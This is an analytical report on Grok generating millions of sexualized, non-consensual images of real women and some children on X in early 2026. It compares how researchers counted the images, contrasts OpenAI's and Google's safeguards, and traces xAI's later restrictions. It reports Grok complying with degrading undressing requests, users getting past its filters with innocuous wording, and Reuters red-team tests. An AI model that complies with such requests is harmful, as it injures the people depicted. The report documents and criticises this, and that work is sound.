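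Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed @Grok's output for 24 hours. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that Oh identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. According to TechSpot, she tracked the account on 5 to 6 January, and other leading sites for such images averaged a combined 79 an hour. Indicator mistakenly gave 6,700 as the total for the day, which was actually about 161,000.

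The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a nonprofit research group, searched X by keyword for one hour on 7 January. CIR's *Grok'd* reports more than 1,641 requests, 1,168 of them about women and 457 about men. CIR classed 98 percent of the requests about women and 66 percent of those about men as sexualized. Requests about men more often sought to ridicule them, for example by making them fat or dressing them as terrorists. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording that had no other purpose, so CIR argued that X could have blocked them easily. That argument is convincing for the copied requests, although users would soon have tried other words.

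The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to Conger and colleagues, it counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model assessed the content and the person's age, according to Red Hot Cyber. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* includes a table listing 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, 101 of which probably showed children.

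The center then scaled these results up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made in the period, giving an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 sexualized images of children. Over the eleven days, that averages about 190 sexualized images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds.

Those exact totals look more precise than they are. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X. With only 101 images of children, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the model judged every age correctly. The total for all sexualized images is much less sensitive to chance. It depends mainly on the definition and on how well the model applied it. (The figure for children covers photorealistic images. The center estimated a further 9,900 in a cartoon style.)

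In The New York Times, Conger and colleagues counted only sexualized images of women. They took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, which recorded more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January. They ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41 percent of the posts most likely contained sexualized images of women. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images gives an estimate of 1.8 million.

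| Count | Period | What it covered | Result | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Requests to put someone in a bikini | 102 requests, 28 at least partly successful | About 610 requests |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images | No total estimated |
| Oh | 24 hours on 5–6 January | Suggestive or nudifying images | About 161,000 images | 6,700 images |
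| CIR | One hour on 7 January | Requests matching keywords | More than 1,641 requests | 1,641 requests |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of men, women and children | About 3 million images | About 11,400 images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 1.8 million images | About 8,300 images |

### Why the figures differ

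Much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million exists because the lower figure counts only women. If women made up 81 percent of the center's sexualized images, the same share as in Bouchaud's images of people in minimal attire, the center's figure for women would be about 2.4 million, which would close half the gap. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* attributes a lower figure to the center, almost two million images of women. That figure would close nearly all of the gap, but the newspaper may have taken it from The Times's estimate.

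The rest probably comes from what each group counted as sexual. The center included swimwear, so a woman on a beach in a bikini counted. The Times used a model to judge whether a picture was sexual, and its article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which companies use to flag unacceptable content. Such a tool may well not flag an ordinary beach picture. Neither rule is clearly better for measuring undressing. The center's rule includes a woman whose coat Grok replaced with a bikini, but also a woman who was already wearing one.

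Musk sued the center in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust the center because it campaigns against X can use The Times's estimate instead, which is of the same order of magnitude.

The Reuters and CIR figures are far smaller because they count only requests that researchers found. At The Times's average rate, @Grok would have posted nearly 1,400 sexualized images of women in ten minutes, whereas Reuters found 28 successful or partly successful edits. The rate on 2 January may have been below average, but it is unlikely to have been 50 times lower. Reuters more likely saw a small part of the traffic, and it said it could not determine the full scale. The AI-detection company Copyleaks similarly estimated about one non-consensual sexualized image a minute in "the observed image stream" on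 31 December, which is a minimum for the images it could see, not a rate for all of X.

None of the large counts measured consent. Fontana and colleagues came closest, though for a later period. They collected more than two million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after X had restricted image generation, and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. They counted a conversation only if a user had asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and Grok had complied. An AI model judged whether Grok had complied by comparing the pictures before and after.

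About 3 percent of the conversations met this test. This figure is not directly comparable to the center's 65 percent, because the restrictions and the stricter definition both lower it. The model first flagged 2,643 conversations, but human annotation lowered the estimate to about 1,500, which suggests how much automated labels can overstate. The Times and Bouchaud also checked some images by hand, and their models had an easier task, since a bikini is simpler to recognize than a lack of consent.

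Fontana and colleagues also found that about 81 percent of the targets were women or presented as feminine, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. Bouchaud had found recognizable public figures in only 6 percent of all Grok's images at New Year, although Gemini would have missed people known only to a small following. The number of victims remains unknown. A user could ask for ten versions of one photograph, so 1.8 million images could show far fewer than 1.8 million women.

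### Did Musk's posts cause the surge?

The strongest evidence that they did is the jump in volume. In the nine days before Musk's posts, Grok produced 311,762 images on X, about 35,000 a day. In the nine days from 31 December, it produced about 490,000 a day, 14 times as many.

The button fits the timing less well. It was on X's website for about seven of those nine quieter days, so it cannot have set off the surge by itself. However, these totals cover only images that @Grok posted, not edits that people made with the button and kept on the Grok website. They therefore show only that the button did not immediately send large numbers of people to the account.

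The growth may have begun before Musk joined in. The center's total of about 4.6 million images starts on 29 December, and The Times's total of more than 4.4 million starts on 31 December. The difference is about 200,000 images for 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day, roughly three times the average for the nine days. This estimate is uncertain because it is a small difference between two large totals from different organizations. If The Times rounded down from just under 4.5 million, the estimate would fall to about 50,000 a day. If the two organizations counted differently, the apparent rise could disappear.

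AI Forensics says that requests to undress people escalated throughout December, and its entry about the two girls is dated three days before Musk's bikini picture. So Musk probably gave a large boost to a trend that was already growing. He had a vast audience, and by making himself the subject he presented the trend as harmless fun.

It is harder to say how much Musk influenced the count. Many people post photographs of themselves dressed up on New Year's Eve. People who saw an altered picture also learned how to make one, and by 2 January the press was spreading the news as well. Once enough people had seen an example, the count would have risen for several days from copying alone. Hourly figures from before and after Musk's first post would separate his influence from these causes much better than nine-day totals do.

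Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote on 6 January 2026 that X had seen the highest engagement in its history over four days that month. Bier did not mention the images, and other news could have contributed.

### Which tool made the pictures

Many people blamed spicy mode. Dawn quotes an X user who thought a December update had introduced "a new 'spicy mode'" and caused the problem, though the preset was almost five months old by then. On 5 January Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, also spoke of X or Grok "now offering a spicy mode" when condemning childlike sexual images. Fortune (2026) more accurately traced the escalation to late December, when Grok apparently began granting many requests to alter pictures that other people had posted.

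Users got the bikini pictures on X by typing requests to @Grok, without using the Spicy preset. @Grok had made the same kind of picture in May, before the preset existed. It also had a different limit from Spicy, which mainly offered nudity. The Washington Post found, in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, that @Grok would not show people naked in January, though it repeatedly followed instructions to dress women in almost nothing.

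The companies told Canada's Privacy Commissioner that users had got around the checks with innocuous-sounding terms. AI Forensics says they did not need to, because simple requests worked. Both accounts can fit a plain request for swimwear, which contains no sexual words but does not disguise what the user wants. Calling such a request circumvention is generous to xAI, since swimwear was the obvious thing to ask for and Grok had been granting such requests since the spring.

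Standalone Grok produced images and videos far more graphic than anything @Grok was posting. On 7 January WIRED and AI Forensics reported on a sample of about 800 from Grok Imagine, which included full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics later examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it showed people who might be minors, and the group passed this material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that handles reports of CSAM.

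These samples show what the tool could make but are weak evidence of how often it did so. Researchers could study only the part of standalone Grok's output that links had exposed. People who share links to explicit videos are unlikely to be typical users, so a sample collected this way may be overwhelmingly sexual even if most of what Grok Imagine produces is not. The finished file also may not show which preset the user chose, whether they typed their own instructions, or whether an adult in it was real.

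There is better evidence that standalone Grok would alter a photograph of a real child. A CIR staff member uploaded a childhood picture of themselves to the Grok website, which returned it with the child in a bikini and did not require identification. This was only one test, but CIR knew who the child was and that the original photograph was real.

The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds and removes CSAM, found users of a dark-web forum boasting that they had used Grok Imagine to make sexualized and topless images of girls. The foundation's analysts confirmed finding criminal images of children aged 11 to 13, and said these appeared to come from the tool. The analysts could judge the images for themselves, but the link to Grok seems to rest at least partly on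 the forum users' claims. The posts also do not establish whether anyone had selected Spicy.

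## How OpenAI and Google handled sexual images in the same period

ChatGPT and Gemini could also edit photographs of real people in the winter of 2025–26, and WIRED reported in December 2025 that people had used both to put clothed women in bikinis. Neither tool produced a visible wave of images like the one on X, where Conger and colleagues estimated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. Outsiders cannot count what people make in private chats, so the true gap may be smaller than it looks. But since the rivals' tools could make the same kind of edit, the gap must come from what the companies built around them.

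### The rules on paper

OpenAI's rule on photographs was stricter than xAI's. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, OpenAI told users not to edit a picture of any real person "without their explicit consent", and it separately banned non-consensual intimate imagery. xAI had banned only pornographic likenesses, which left out most bikini pictures. OpenAI's rule included those pictures because it applied to every edit. Read literally, it also prohibited brightening a group photograph without the consent of everyone in it. OpenAI could not check consent any better than xAI could, so the rule mainly gave it grounds to act against users afterwards.

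OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October, banned "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" and any sexualization of people under 18, but did not generally ban sexual content involving adults. OpenAI restricted erotic images in the product itself. When it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it wrote in the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it aimed to prevent erotic imagery and had extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes.

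Google's rules were broadly similar. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' policies and recorded Google's as explicitly prohibiting sexual content. It recorded the same for OpenAI, whose wording is narrower, so its table may omit exceptions at Google too. For video, The Verge's *xAI’s new Grok image and video generator has a ‘spicy’ mode* observed that Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora tried to block the sort of material that xAI offered as a menu option.

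OpenAI moved some way toward xAI on political images but kept its limits on sexual pictures of real people. It had tried to block all pictures of public figures in its older DALL·E models. In March 2025 it began allowing them, with an opt-out for anyone who objected, partly to make room for satire and political speech. It also began allowing symbols such as swastikas in some contexts. The Decoder pointed out that this shift came as competitors like xAI were taking a more permissive approach.

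### How OpenAI enforced its rules

OpenAI checked requests for pictures in ChatGPT at several stages. The chatbot could refuse a request. Classifiers then scanned the text and any uploaded image, and could block the request before a picture was generated. Other software scanned the finished picture for CSAM, and a separate model trained on OpenAI's policies determined whether the user saw it.

xAI also had filters on requests and outputs, so the number of layers doesn't explain much. But OpenAI did not offer erotic pictures of anyone, so its filters did not have to work out whether the woman in one existed, as xAI's did. OpenAI also used the clue that a photograph provides: it wrote in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that it applied tighter restrictions, particularly on nudity, whenever a conversation included images of real people.

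OpenAI's rules were stricter for children and, at launch, allowed no edits to uploaded photographs of them. To enforce this, OpenAI needed a classifier that could recognize children, which it tested on close to 4,000 images. The classifier correctly labeled 97 percent of the realistic images of children but only 78 percent of the realistic images of adults. About one in five of the images it labeled as a child did not show one. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults must have been unable to edit photographs of themselves in ChatGPT.

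OpenAI published figures for this trade-off. On 364 erotic test requests drawn from human testers' attempts to break the system, the filters alone kept out forbidden pictures 97.1 percent of the time and wrongly refused 8.8 percent of acceptable requests. When the chatbot could also refuse, forbidden pictures were kept out 97.9 percent of the time, but wrongful refusals rose to 11.6 percent.

OpenAI's current image model does better on a different set of hostile prompts. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, reports that 0.52 percent of sexual prompts produced a forbidden image on one version of the model and 1.04 percent on the other, compared with 2.07 percent on its predecessor. Those percentages would fit one, two and four failures in a set of 193 prompts. These numbers are too small to prove an improvement over the predecessor, as OpenAI's own statistics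 confirm.

In the same results, nearly 80 percent of hostile prompts across all categories produced a harmless picture. Only 10 to 15 percent of sexual prompts did, and OpenAI's moderation blocked almost all the rest. This suggests that OpenAI relies on filters to stop sexual images, rather than on a model that can't make them, and that ChatGPT might behave much like Grok without those filters.

### Where the rules leaked

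In May 2025, before Spicy existed, Google released Try It On, a shopping tool that lets people upload a photograph of themselves to see how clothes would look. Reporters instead uploaded pictures of famous men, including Vice President J. D. Vance and Pope Leo XIV, and the tool gave the men breasts when the reporters chose women's clothes. It also sexualized photographs of minors, according to *Google's New AI Puts Breasts on Minors*. The reporters had asked only for clothes. A ban on sexual content does little when a model adds such content unasked, as Grok did with Taylor Swift that August.

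Reuters made the clearest direct comparison between Grok and its rivals. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, photographed themselves fully clothed and asked the Grok chatbot to show them or their colleagues in sexual or humiliating poses. They invented scenarios in which the person had not consented, and often added that the person was shy or had been abused. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the reporters ran one round from 14 to 16 January 2026 and another on 27 and 28 January, both after X announced new limits on Grok's public posts.

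Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. In 17 of the 45 cases, the reporter had said the picture was meant to degrade the person. Only seven of the failed requests got a message calling them inappropriate. Others ended in an error, no response or a picture of somebody else. Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time.

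The test was easy for ChatGPT and Gemini, though, because the reporters said in their requests that they were doing something wrong. Someone who wants such a picture will normally leave that out, and the edits WIRED reported in December show that some people succeeded. The Reuters result is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT and Gemini were secure, but it is strong evidence that Grok was not, since Grok mostly complied even when the reporters told it what was wrong with the request.

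Yang and colleagues tested how much the response of the companies' software depends on the wording of an instruction, which Reuters had left open. They paired each of 660 pictures, half of them harmless, with nine standard instructions. Some instructions were neutral (improve the quality), some reduced the risk (blur anything sensitive) and some were general requests for harmful material. They sent all 5,940 combinations to image models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba.

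| Share of requests blocked | Gemini | OpenAI | Alibaba, online service | Alibaba, downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Neutral instruction, harmful picture | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Harmful instruction, ordinary photograph | 88.8% | 68.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Gemini and OpenAI's model reacted far more to the user's text than to the picture. OpenAI's model refused one of the harmful instructions every time and allowed another in a third of cases, although OpenAI's moderation tool rated the two as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model was reacting to particular words, the same weakness that the companies behind Grok described to Canada's Privacy Commissioner.

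The exception was uploaded sexual images, which OpenAI's model edited only 14.8 percent of the time and Gemini 24.4 percent, far less often than harmless ones. Nudity filters are a mature technology, but they do little to prevent undressing, because the photograph a user uploads shows a clothed woman.

The last row of the table is closest to that situation, and there OpenAI's model returned a picture for nearly a third of the requests. This doesn't mean that a third of attempts to undress somebody would have worked. The harmful instructions were not specifically sexual, and Yang and colleagues did not record whether the pictures were harmful. They also used the companies' services for developers, which may have different checks from the consumer apps. Still, the figure makes WIRED's report easy to believe.

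In a smaller WIRED test in June 2026, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused two requests for sexualized pictures of celebrities. Gemini refused one but for the other produced a picture of a celebrity caught in a giant's hand, IBTimes UK reported. Such a picture may appeal to a fetish without containing anything a nudity filter would detect. Two prompts are too few to rank the companies.

### OpenAI's plan for adult content

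In mid-October 2025, about ten weeks after xAI launched Spicy, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When criticized, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Musk made the same argument for Grok the following January, that adults should be able to choose for themselves.

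OpenAI was planning a much narrower mode than Spicy. According to Parameter, it would have let adults who passed an age check have sexual conversations in text, but kept the limits on explicit images, audio and video. TechSpot reported that Altman said the mode would not turn ChatGPT into a pornography generator.

OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025. It moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 and then postponed it again, saying it had more important upgrades to finish, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to opposition from those groups and noted that OpenAI had announced the end of its Sora video app the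 same week.

OpenAI itself said it wanted to concentrate on its main products, the reason it also gave for closing Sora. It cited unresolved safety and compliance concerns too, including the need to keep explicit material away from minors, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* summarized. Both reasons could be true, and pressure from investors could have contributed, but there is no good way to tell from outside which mattered most.

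The concern about minors, at least, was real. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is an adult. Adults complained that it had mistaken them for teenagers, and OpenAI sent them to Persona, an identity-checking company, to correct the error. For an adult mode, mistaking a child for an adult is worse, because the child has no reason to complain. OpenAI has also had trouble protecting the minors it does identify. In August 2026 it gave users it judged to be 13 to 17 a version of ChatGPT with tighter limits on sexual content, described in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). By October, Common Sense Media had found that the promised guardrails were not working properly, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

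The Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026 and that ChatGPT was still restricting erotic requests. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, again ban non-consensual intimate content but not adult sexual content in general, so OpenAI could revive the plan without changing the policies.

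If OpenAI had launched the mode on time, ChatGPT would have been writing erotica for adults in the same weeks that @Grok was undressing women in photos. The plan would not have changed how ChatGPT treated uploaded photos. A company can allow sexual fiction and still refuse to alter pictures of real people, and that refusal is what protects people who never agreed to take part.

### Four differences between the products

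The table compares the products as they stood between August 2025 and January 2026.

| | Grok | ChatGPT | Sora | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images permitted? | Yes, of invented adults | No | No | No |
| Age check | A birth year the user entered before using Spicy | Software that predicted age, from January 2026 | Tighter limits for teenagers | No adult mode to protect |
| Results posted publicly? | Yes, by @Grok; not in standalone Grok | No | Only if the user chose to post | No |
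| Strangers' photos one tap away? | Yes, on X | No; the user had to find and upload one | No | No; the user had to find and upload one |

Sora is a useful comparison with Grok because OpenAI also ran it as a social network, with a public feed of AI videos that often showed real people. A public feed does not by itself lead users to make undressed images of people on a large scale. OpenAI had been slow to let people upload photographs of others. In a letter to the Senate, it said that only a small group of users could make videos from pictures of real people when it released the first Sora in December 2024.

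The later app let people lend their likeness to others through a feature first called cameos and then characters. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the owner of the likeness decided who could use it, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see every video made with it, including other people's unpublished drafts. A woman whose photograph somebody altered with Grok had none of these powers. By March 2026 Sora also accepted photographs of friends and family if the user declared that the people shown had agreed. Because users could lie about this, OpenAI put stricter limits on these videos than on those made with characters.

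Public replies and easy access to photographs were probably the main reasons individual abuse became a trend on X. Fontana and colleagues contrast Grok's replies in public threads with people's private conversations with ChatGPT. If someone tricked ChatGPT into making a bikini picture, only that person learned that it worked, but a reply from @Grok could show everyone in the thread. However, @Grok had worked this way since the spring of 2025, when only dozens of people seemed to be using it to undress women, so these two features were not enough to start the trend on their own.

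Grok's compliance also mattered, because users who saw it refuse requests in public would have learned that asking was pointless. Comparing companies cannot separate the effect of compliance from that of publicity, since Grok differed from its rivals in both. Standalone Grok could have helped separate them because it was permissive but kept results private, but xAI could not count the harmful images made there.

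Age checks explain the least. A better check would have kept some teenagers away from Spicy, which is worth doing for their sake, but it would not have protected the woman in the photograph, because a verified adult can digitally undress her as easily as a 15-year-old can.

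## What xAI restricted after the scandal, and what it kept

xAI and X changed who could make pictures with Grok three times in about ten weeks. They began with the @Grok account, where everyone could see the results, and reached standalone Grok last.

| Change | @Grok account | Edit image button | Standalone Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January 2026 | Pictures for paying subscribers only | Still free | Still free |
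| 14 January 2026 | No edits that put real people in revealing clothes; new pictures of them in such clothes blocked where illegal | Not named in X's announcement | Not included |
| By 19 March 2026 | No known change | Unclear, since the button led to the Grok website | Grok Imagine for SuperGrok subscribers only |

### The paywall on @Grok

Late on Thursday 8 January, US time, @Grok began answering image requests with a message that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". It was already Friday in Europe, so many reports date the change to 9 January. An X representative told Fortune that they were "looking into" the new restrictions (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

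The message was misleading, because X had limited only @Grok's replies. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* reported that people could still use Grok to edit pictures inside X for free. The Verge also found simple workarounds, and Tech Brew (2026) called the restriction half-hearted at best. Standalone Grok also remained free, and Futurism's timeline of the scandal noted that the web version kept producing extremely graphic images of real people.

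The paywall stopped most people from tagging @Grok for a picture, since most X users don't pay. They could still use the button or the website, but they had to post the result themselves for others to see it, so fewer altered pictures would have appeared automatically under women's photographs. The paywall did much less to stop the most persistent abusers. The writer Ashley St. Clair told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her already had paid, verified status.

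X called the paywall an "extra layer of protection", according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026). It was meant to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, DW, 2026). Subscribers have a payment card on file, so the police can in theory identify who requested an illegal picture.

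Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that this was unconvincing, because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ajder also pointed out that identifying an offender does not stop the model from making the image. Moreover, police will trace a user only if the picture is illegal, and fake pictures of women in bikinis are legal in many places.

Critics were angrier that X was now selling access to the feature people had abused. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change turned making unlawful images "into a premium service". St. Clair called it "a money grab" that left victims and the police to track people down. She also said X had removed her verified status after she complained, without refunding the $8 monthly fee. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the paywall as incomplete and as an attempt to make money from a wave of sexual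 abuse imagery.

A better argument for the paywall than traceability was that an $8 charge discourages the free, impulsive copying that had spread the trend. Social Media Today wrote that the limits slowed the flow of AI-generated nudes on X. But X could have slowed it at least as much by switching off @Grok's edits of people for everybody, and it chose to keep them for subscribers for another six days. That means X put paying users' access ahead of the women in the photographs. It doesn't prove that X was after the money, and nobody has published figures for how many people subscribed in order to make such pictures.

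### The ban of 14 January

X's safety team announced stricter limits on Wednesday 14 January, under pressure from several governments. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok the weekend before, Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation on Monday, and California's attorney general had announced another earlier on Wednesday.

The announcement set different rules for editing and generating pictures. @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, this applied to all users in every country, including subscribers. X blocked users from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such pictures were illegal. This geoblock covered both @Grok and the private Grok tab inside X. X also kept the paywall on @Grok and said it would remove posts containing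 non-consensual nudity or CSAM.

The ban on editing photographs mainly protected private individuals, whom Grok could not reliably draw without one. Famous people needed the geoblock more. The announced rules still let subscribers ask @Grok for an image of an actress in her underwear if they did not start from a photograph and their country had no law against such images.

A geoblock also protects victims poorly because it depends on where the user is, not where the victim lives. Even if the law protects a woman in London, a user abroad can still make the picture and post it on X, where she can see it. Users can also disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. Many laws on intimate images cover only nudity, so X may have found few countries where it had to block bikini pictures.

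X had restricted @Grok and the Grok tab, but the Spicy preset was in standalone Grok. Some news reports nevertheless presented the announcement as a restriction on spicy mode. Kapoor's article begins that way, and the subtitle of *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* refers to X rolling back "spicy" image generation. PBS reported that week that the standalone app was still generating explicit images. On 26 January CBS News reported that both X and standalone Grok still let users digitally undress people without consent.

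Age checks also remained weak. Common Sense Media found that month that the website did not check users' ages, and that the phone app, rated 13+ in Apple's store, only asked users to state their age at sign-up.

### How well the January limits held

Grok mostly complied in Reuters's January tests, which are the most detailed evidence on the chatbot after the new limits. The security company Malwarebytes concluded in *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) that the core pattern of abuse remained. That is fair, though Reuters tested the chatbot, not the public replies that X had promised to fix. Grok complied somewhat less often in the second round of tests, which may be a real improvement or, with so few requests, chance.

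A few weeks into the restrictions, Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the new safeguards stopped some of the more obvious requests but users could get around them with creative wording. Grok now undressed men more readily than women, whereas in August 2025 Spicy had undressed famous women much more readily than famous men. One likely explanation is that xAI adjusted its filters to the pictures that had caused the outrage, most of which showed women. A rule that covered all real people would protect men as well.

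Engadget's finding also affects how to read the Reuters results, because most of the reporters were men asking for pictures of themselves and their colleagues. If Grok was already more restrictive with images of women by then, the Reuters test overstates how often it would have complied with a request about a woman.

Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence on @Grok itself. They found it still producing sexualized pictures of real people in February and March. Probably the January safeguard was still failing to some extent, and users had also to some extent moved to requests it did not cover, such as sexual poses in which the person stays dressed.

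xAI satisfied governments more easily than it satisfied testers. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block five days later, after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia did the same on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February.

### Musk's R-rated standard

On the day of the second announcement, Musk also said that Grok, with the adult setting on, should still allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", in line with R-rated films on Apple TV. In American cinemas, people under 17 need a parent or guardian with them to see an R-rated film. Musk added that the limit would vary with each country's laws. According to RobotDyn's *Elon Musk and Grok’s Daring Adventure in AI Censorship*, his argument rests on the characters being fictional.

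This was stricter than xAI's actual product. A week earlier, WIRED and AI Forensics had described a sample of Grok Imagine's output that included full nudity and sexual acts, well beyond bare chests. So Musk was either announcing a change or describing Grok inaccurately.

Musk also said that day that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, "literally zero". His denial did not cover most of the complaints, because @Grok usually put its victims in bikinis or underwear. The Internet Watch Foundation had also just reported topless images of girls that appeared to come from Grok Imagine.

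A company can enforce this standard in clear cases, such as by allowing a topless image of an imaginary woman but not one of a real classmate. The standard is much less useful when it is unclear whether the person shown is real or an adult.

#### An invented person who looks like a celebrity

Suppose a user describes a singer's hairstyle, build and stage costume without naming her, and gets a picture that any fan would recognize. People who see it will think of the real singer, and she suffers the same humiliation as if the user had named her, even though the woman in the picture is imaginary in the sense that the request included no photograph. The Verge's Taylor Swift video already showed what happens when software treats everything Grok draws as fiction.

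A better test is whether an ordinary viewer would take the picture for a particular real person. xAI could partly enforce this by comparing faces in generated sexual images with those of well-known people. This would sometimes block images that resemble someone by chance, and it wouldn't protect a woman who isn't famous unless xAI also collected images of her face, which she might reasonably not want. For private individuals, refusing sexual edits of uploaded photographs remains the better protection.

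#### A real adult who consents

An adult may want a nude picture made from her own photograph, perhaps because she sells such pictures for a living. Musk's words "not real ones" exclude this. The comparison with R-rated films suggests allowing it, because their actors are real people who agreed to appear, usually under a contract that says what the film will show. But raters see a finished film, whereas Grok makes a new picture for each user and nobody reviews it first.

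A total ban on these edits is better than an exception for consent, because xAI cannot tell from a photograph whether the woman in it agreed to the edit, and anyone can tick a box saying that she did. The ban inconveniences consenting adults, but an exception that relied on users' honesty would leave everyone else unprotected. xAI could allow such pictures safely only if it verified the person's identity and gave her control over each result, much as OpenAI did for likenesses in its Sora app.

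#### A drawn character of unclear age

Fictional characters have no verifiable age, so a user can declare that a small, childlike anime character is 25, or 300. The word "adult" in the standard doesn't settle whether Grok should accept that age. The problem is common, since the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates for the New Year period included thousands of sexualized cartoon-style images of children.

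Apparent age is the only workable test, since a viewer or a classifier can judge only the picture. If a character could reasonably pass for a child, Grok should not draw her naked, whatever age the user gives. This would block some characters meant to be adults, especially in anime, where grown women often have large eyes and round faces, but that is a small loss. The system prompt dated February 2026 was more permissive. It instructed Grok to refuse once a request about a child was "explicitly clear", and users who invent an age are trying to keep their requests from being that clear.

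Letting the limit vary by country is sensible for images of invented adults, because countries disagree about nudity in entertainment and the images don't depict a real person who could be harmed in another country. X's geoblock applied the same approach to images of real people, where it makes far less sense.

### The March limit and later findings

By 19 March 2026, only SuperGrok subscribers could use Grok Imagine on both the website and the phone app. This was the first of the three changes to limit standalone Grok, which had made the most explicit material throughout the scandal. It also restored the paywall that xAI had dropped in August 2025.

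It is unclear whether xAI meant this paywall as a safety measure. Video is expensive to generate, and SpaceX's AI segment was losing billions of dollars, so the company had a good reason to stop offering it for free. SuperGrok cost $30 a month when Spicy launched, nearly four times the $8 that St. Clair paid for X, so this paywall probably put off more casual users than the January one did. But the objection to charging for abuse applies too, perhaps more strongly, since subscribers were paying for the tool that could make nude videos.

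In April NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE (2026)), the campaign group that had objected to Spicy before its launch. That is far fewer than the thousands an hour that researchers counted in January, but the two figures come from very different methods, and reporters searching by hand find only part of what exists. NCOSE also said that its own researchers had held sexually explicit conversations with "Good Rudi", a Grok character meant for children.

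WIRED reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. Its reporters examined public creations made with Grok Imagine and found photorealistic, explicit images of celebrities, according to IBTimes UK. xAI took down the links WIRED had found.

Social Media Today treated this as proof that Grok was still generating such images. That may well be right, but a picture made in January could still have been online in June, and the March paywall could not have stopped it. Hosting such images is in some ways less excusable than generating them, because xAI has only seconds to check a new picture but had no such limit on searching its own public pages, where reporters found the images first.

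### Spicy mode in late 2026

The name "spicy mode" now has at least three meanings. xAI launched it as a preset that turned a still picture into a sexualized video. Gizmodo later described it as a mode for making both images and videos. Kapoor used it for typed requests to undress someone, which did not need the preset. Musk's standard concerned a separate setting, the one for adult content, which determines what Grok may show.

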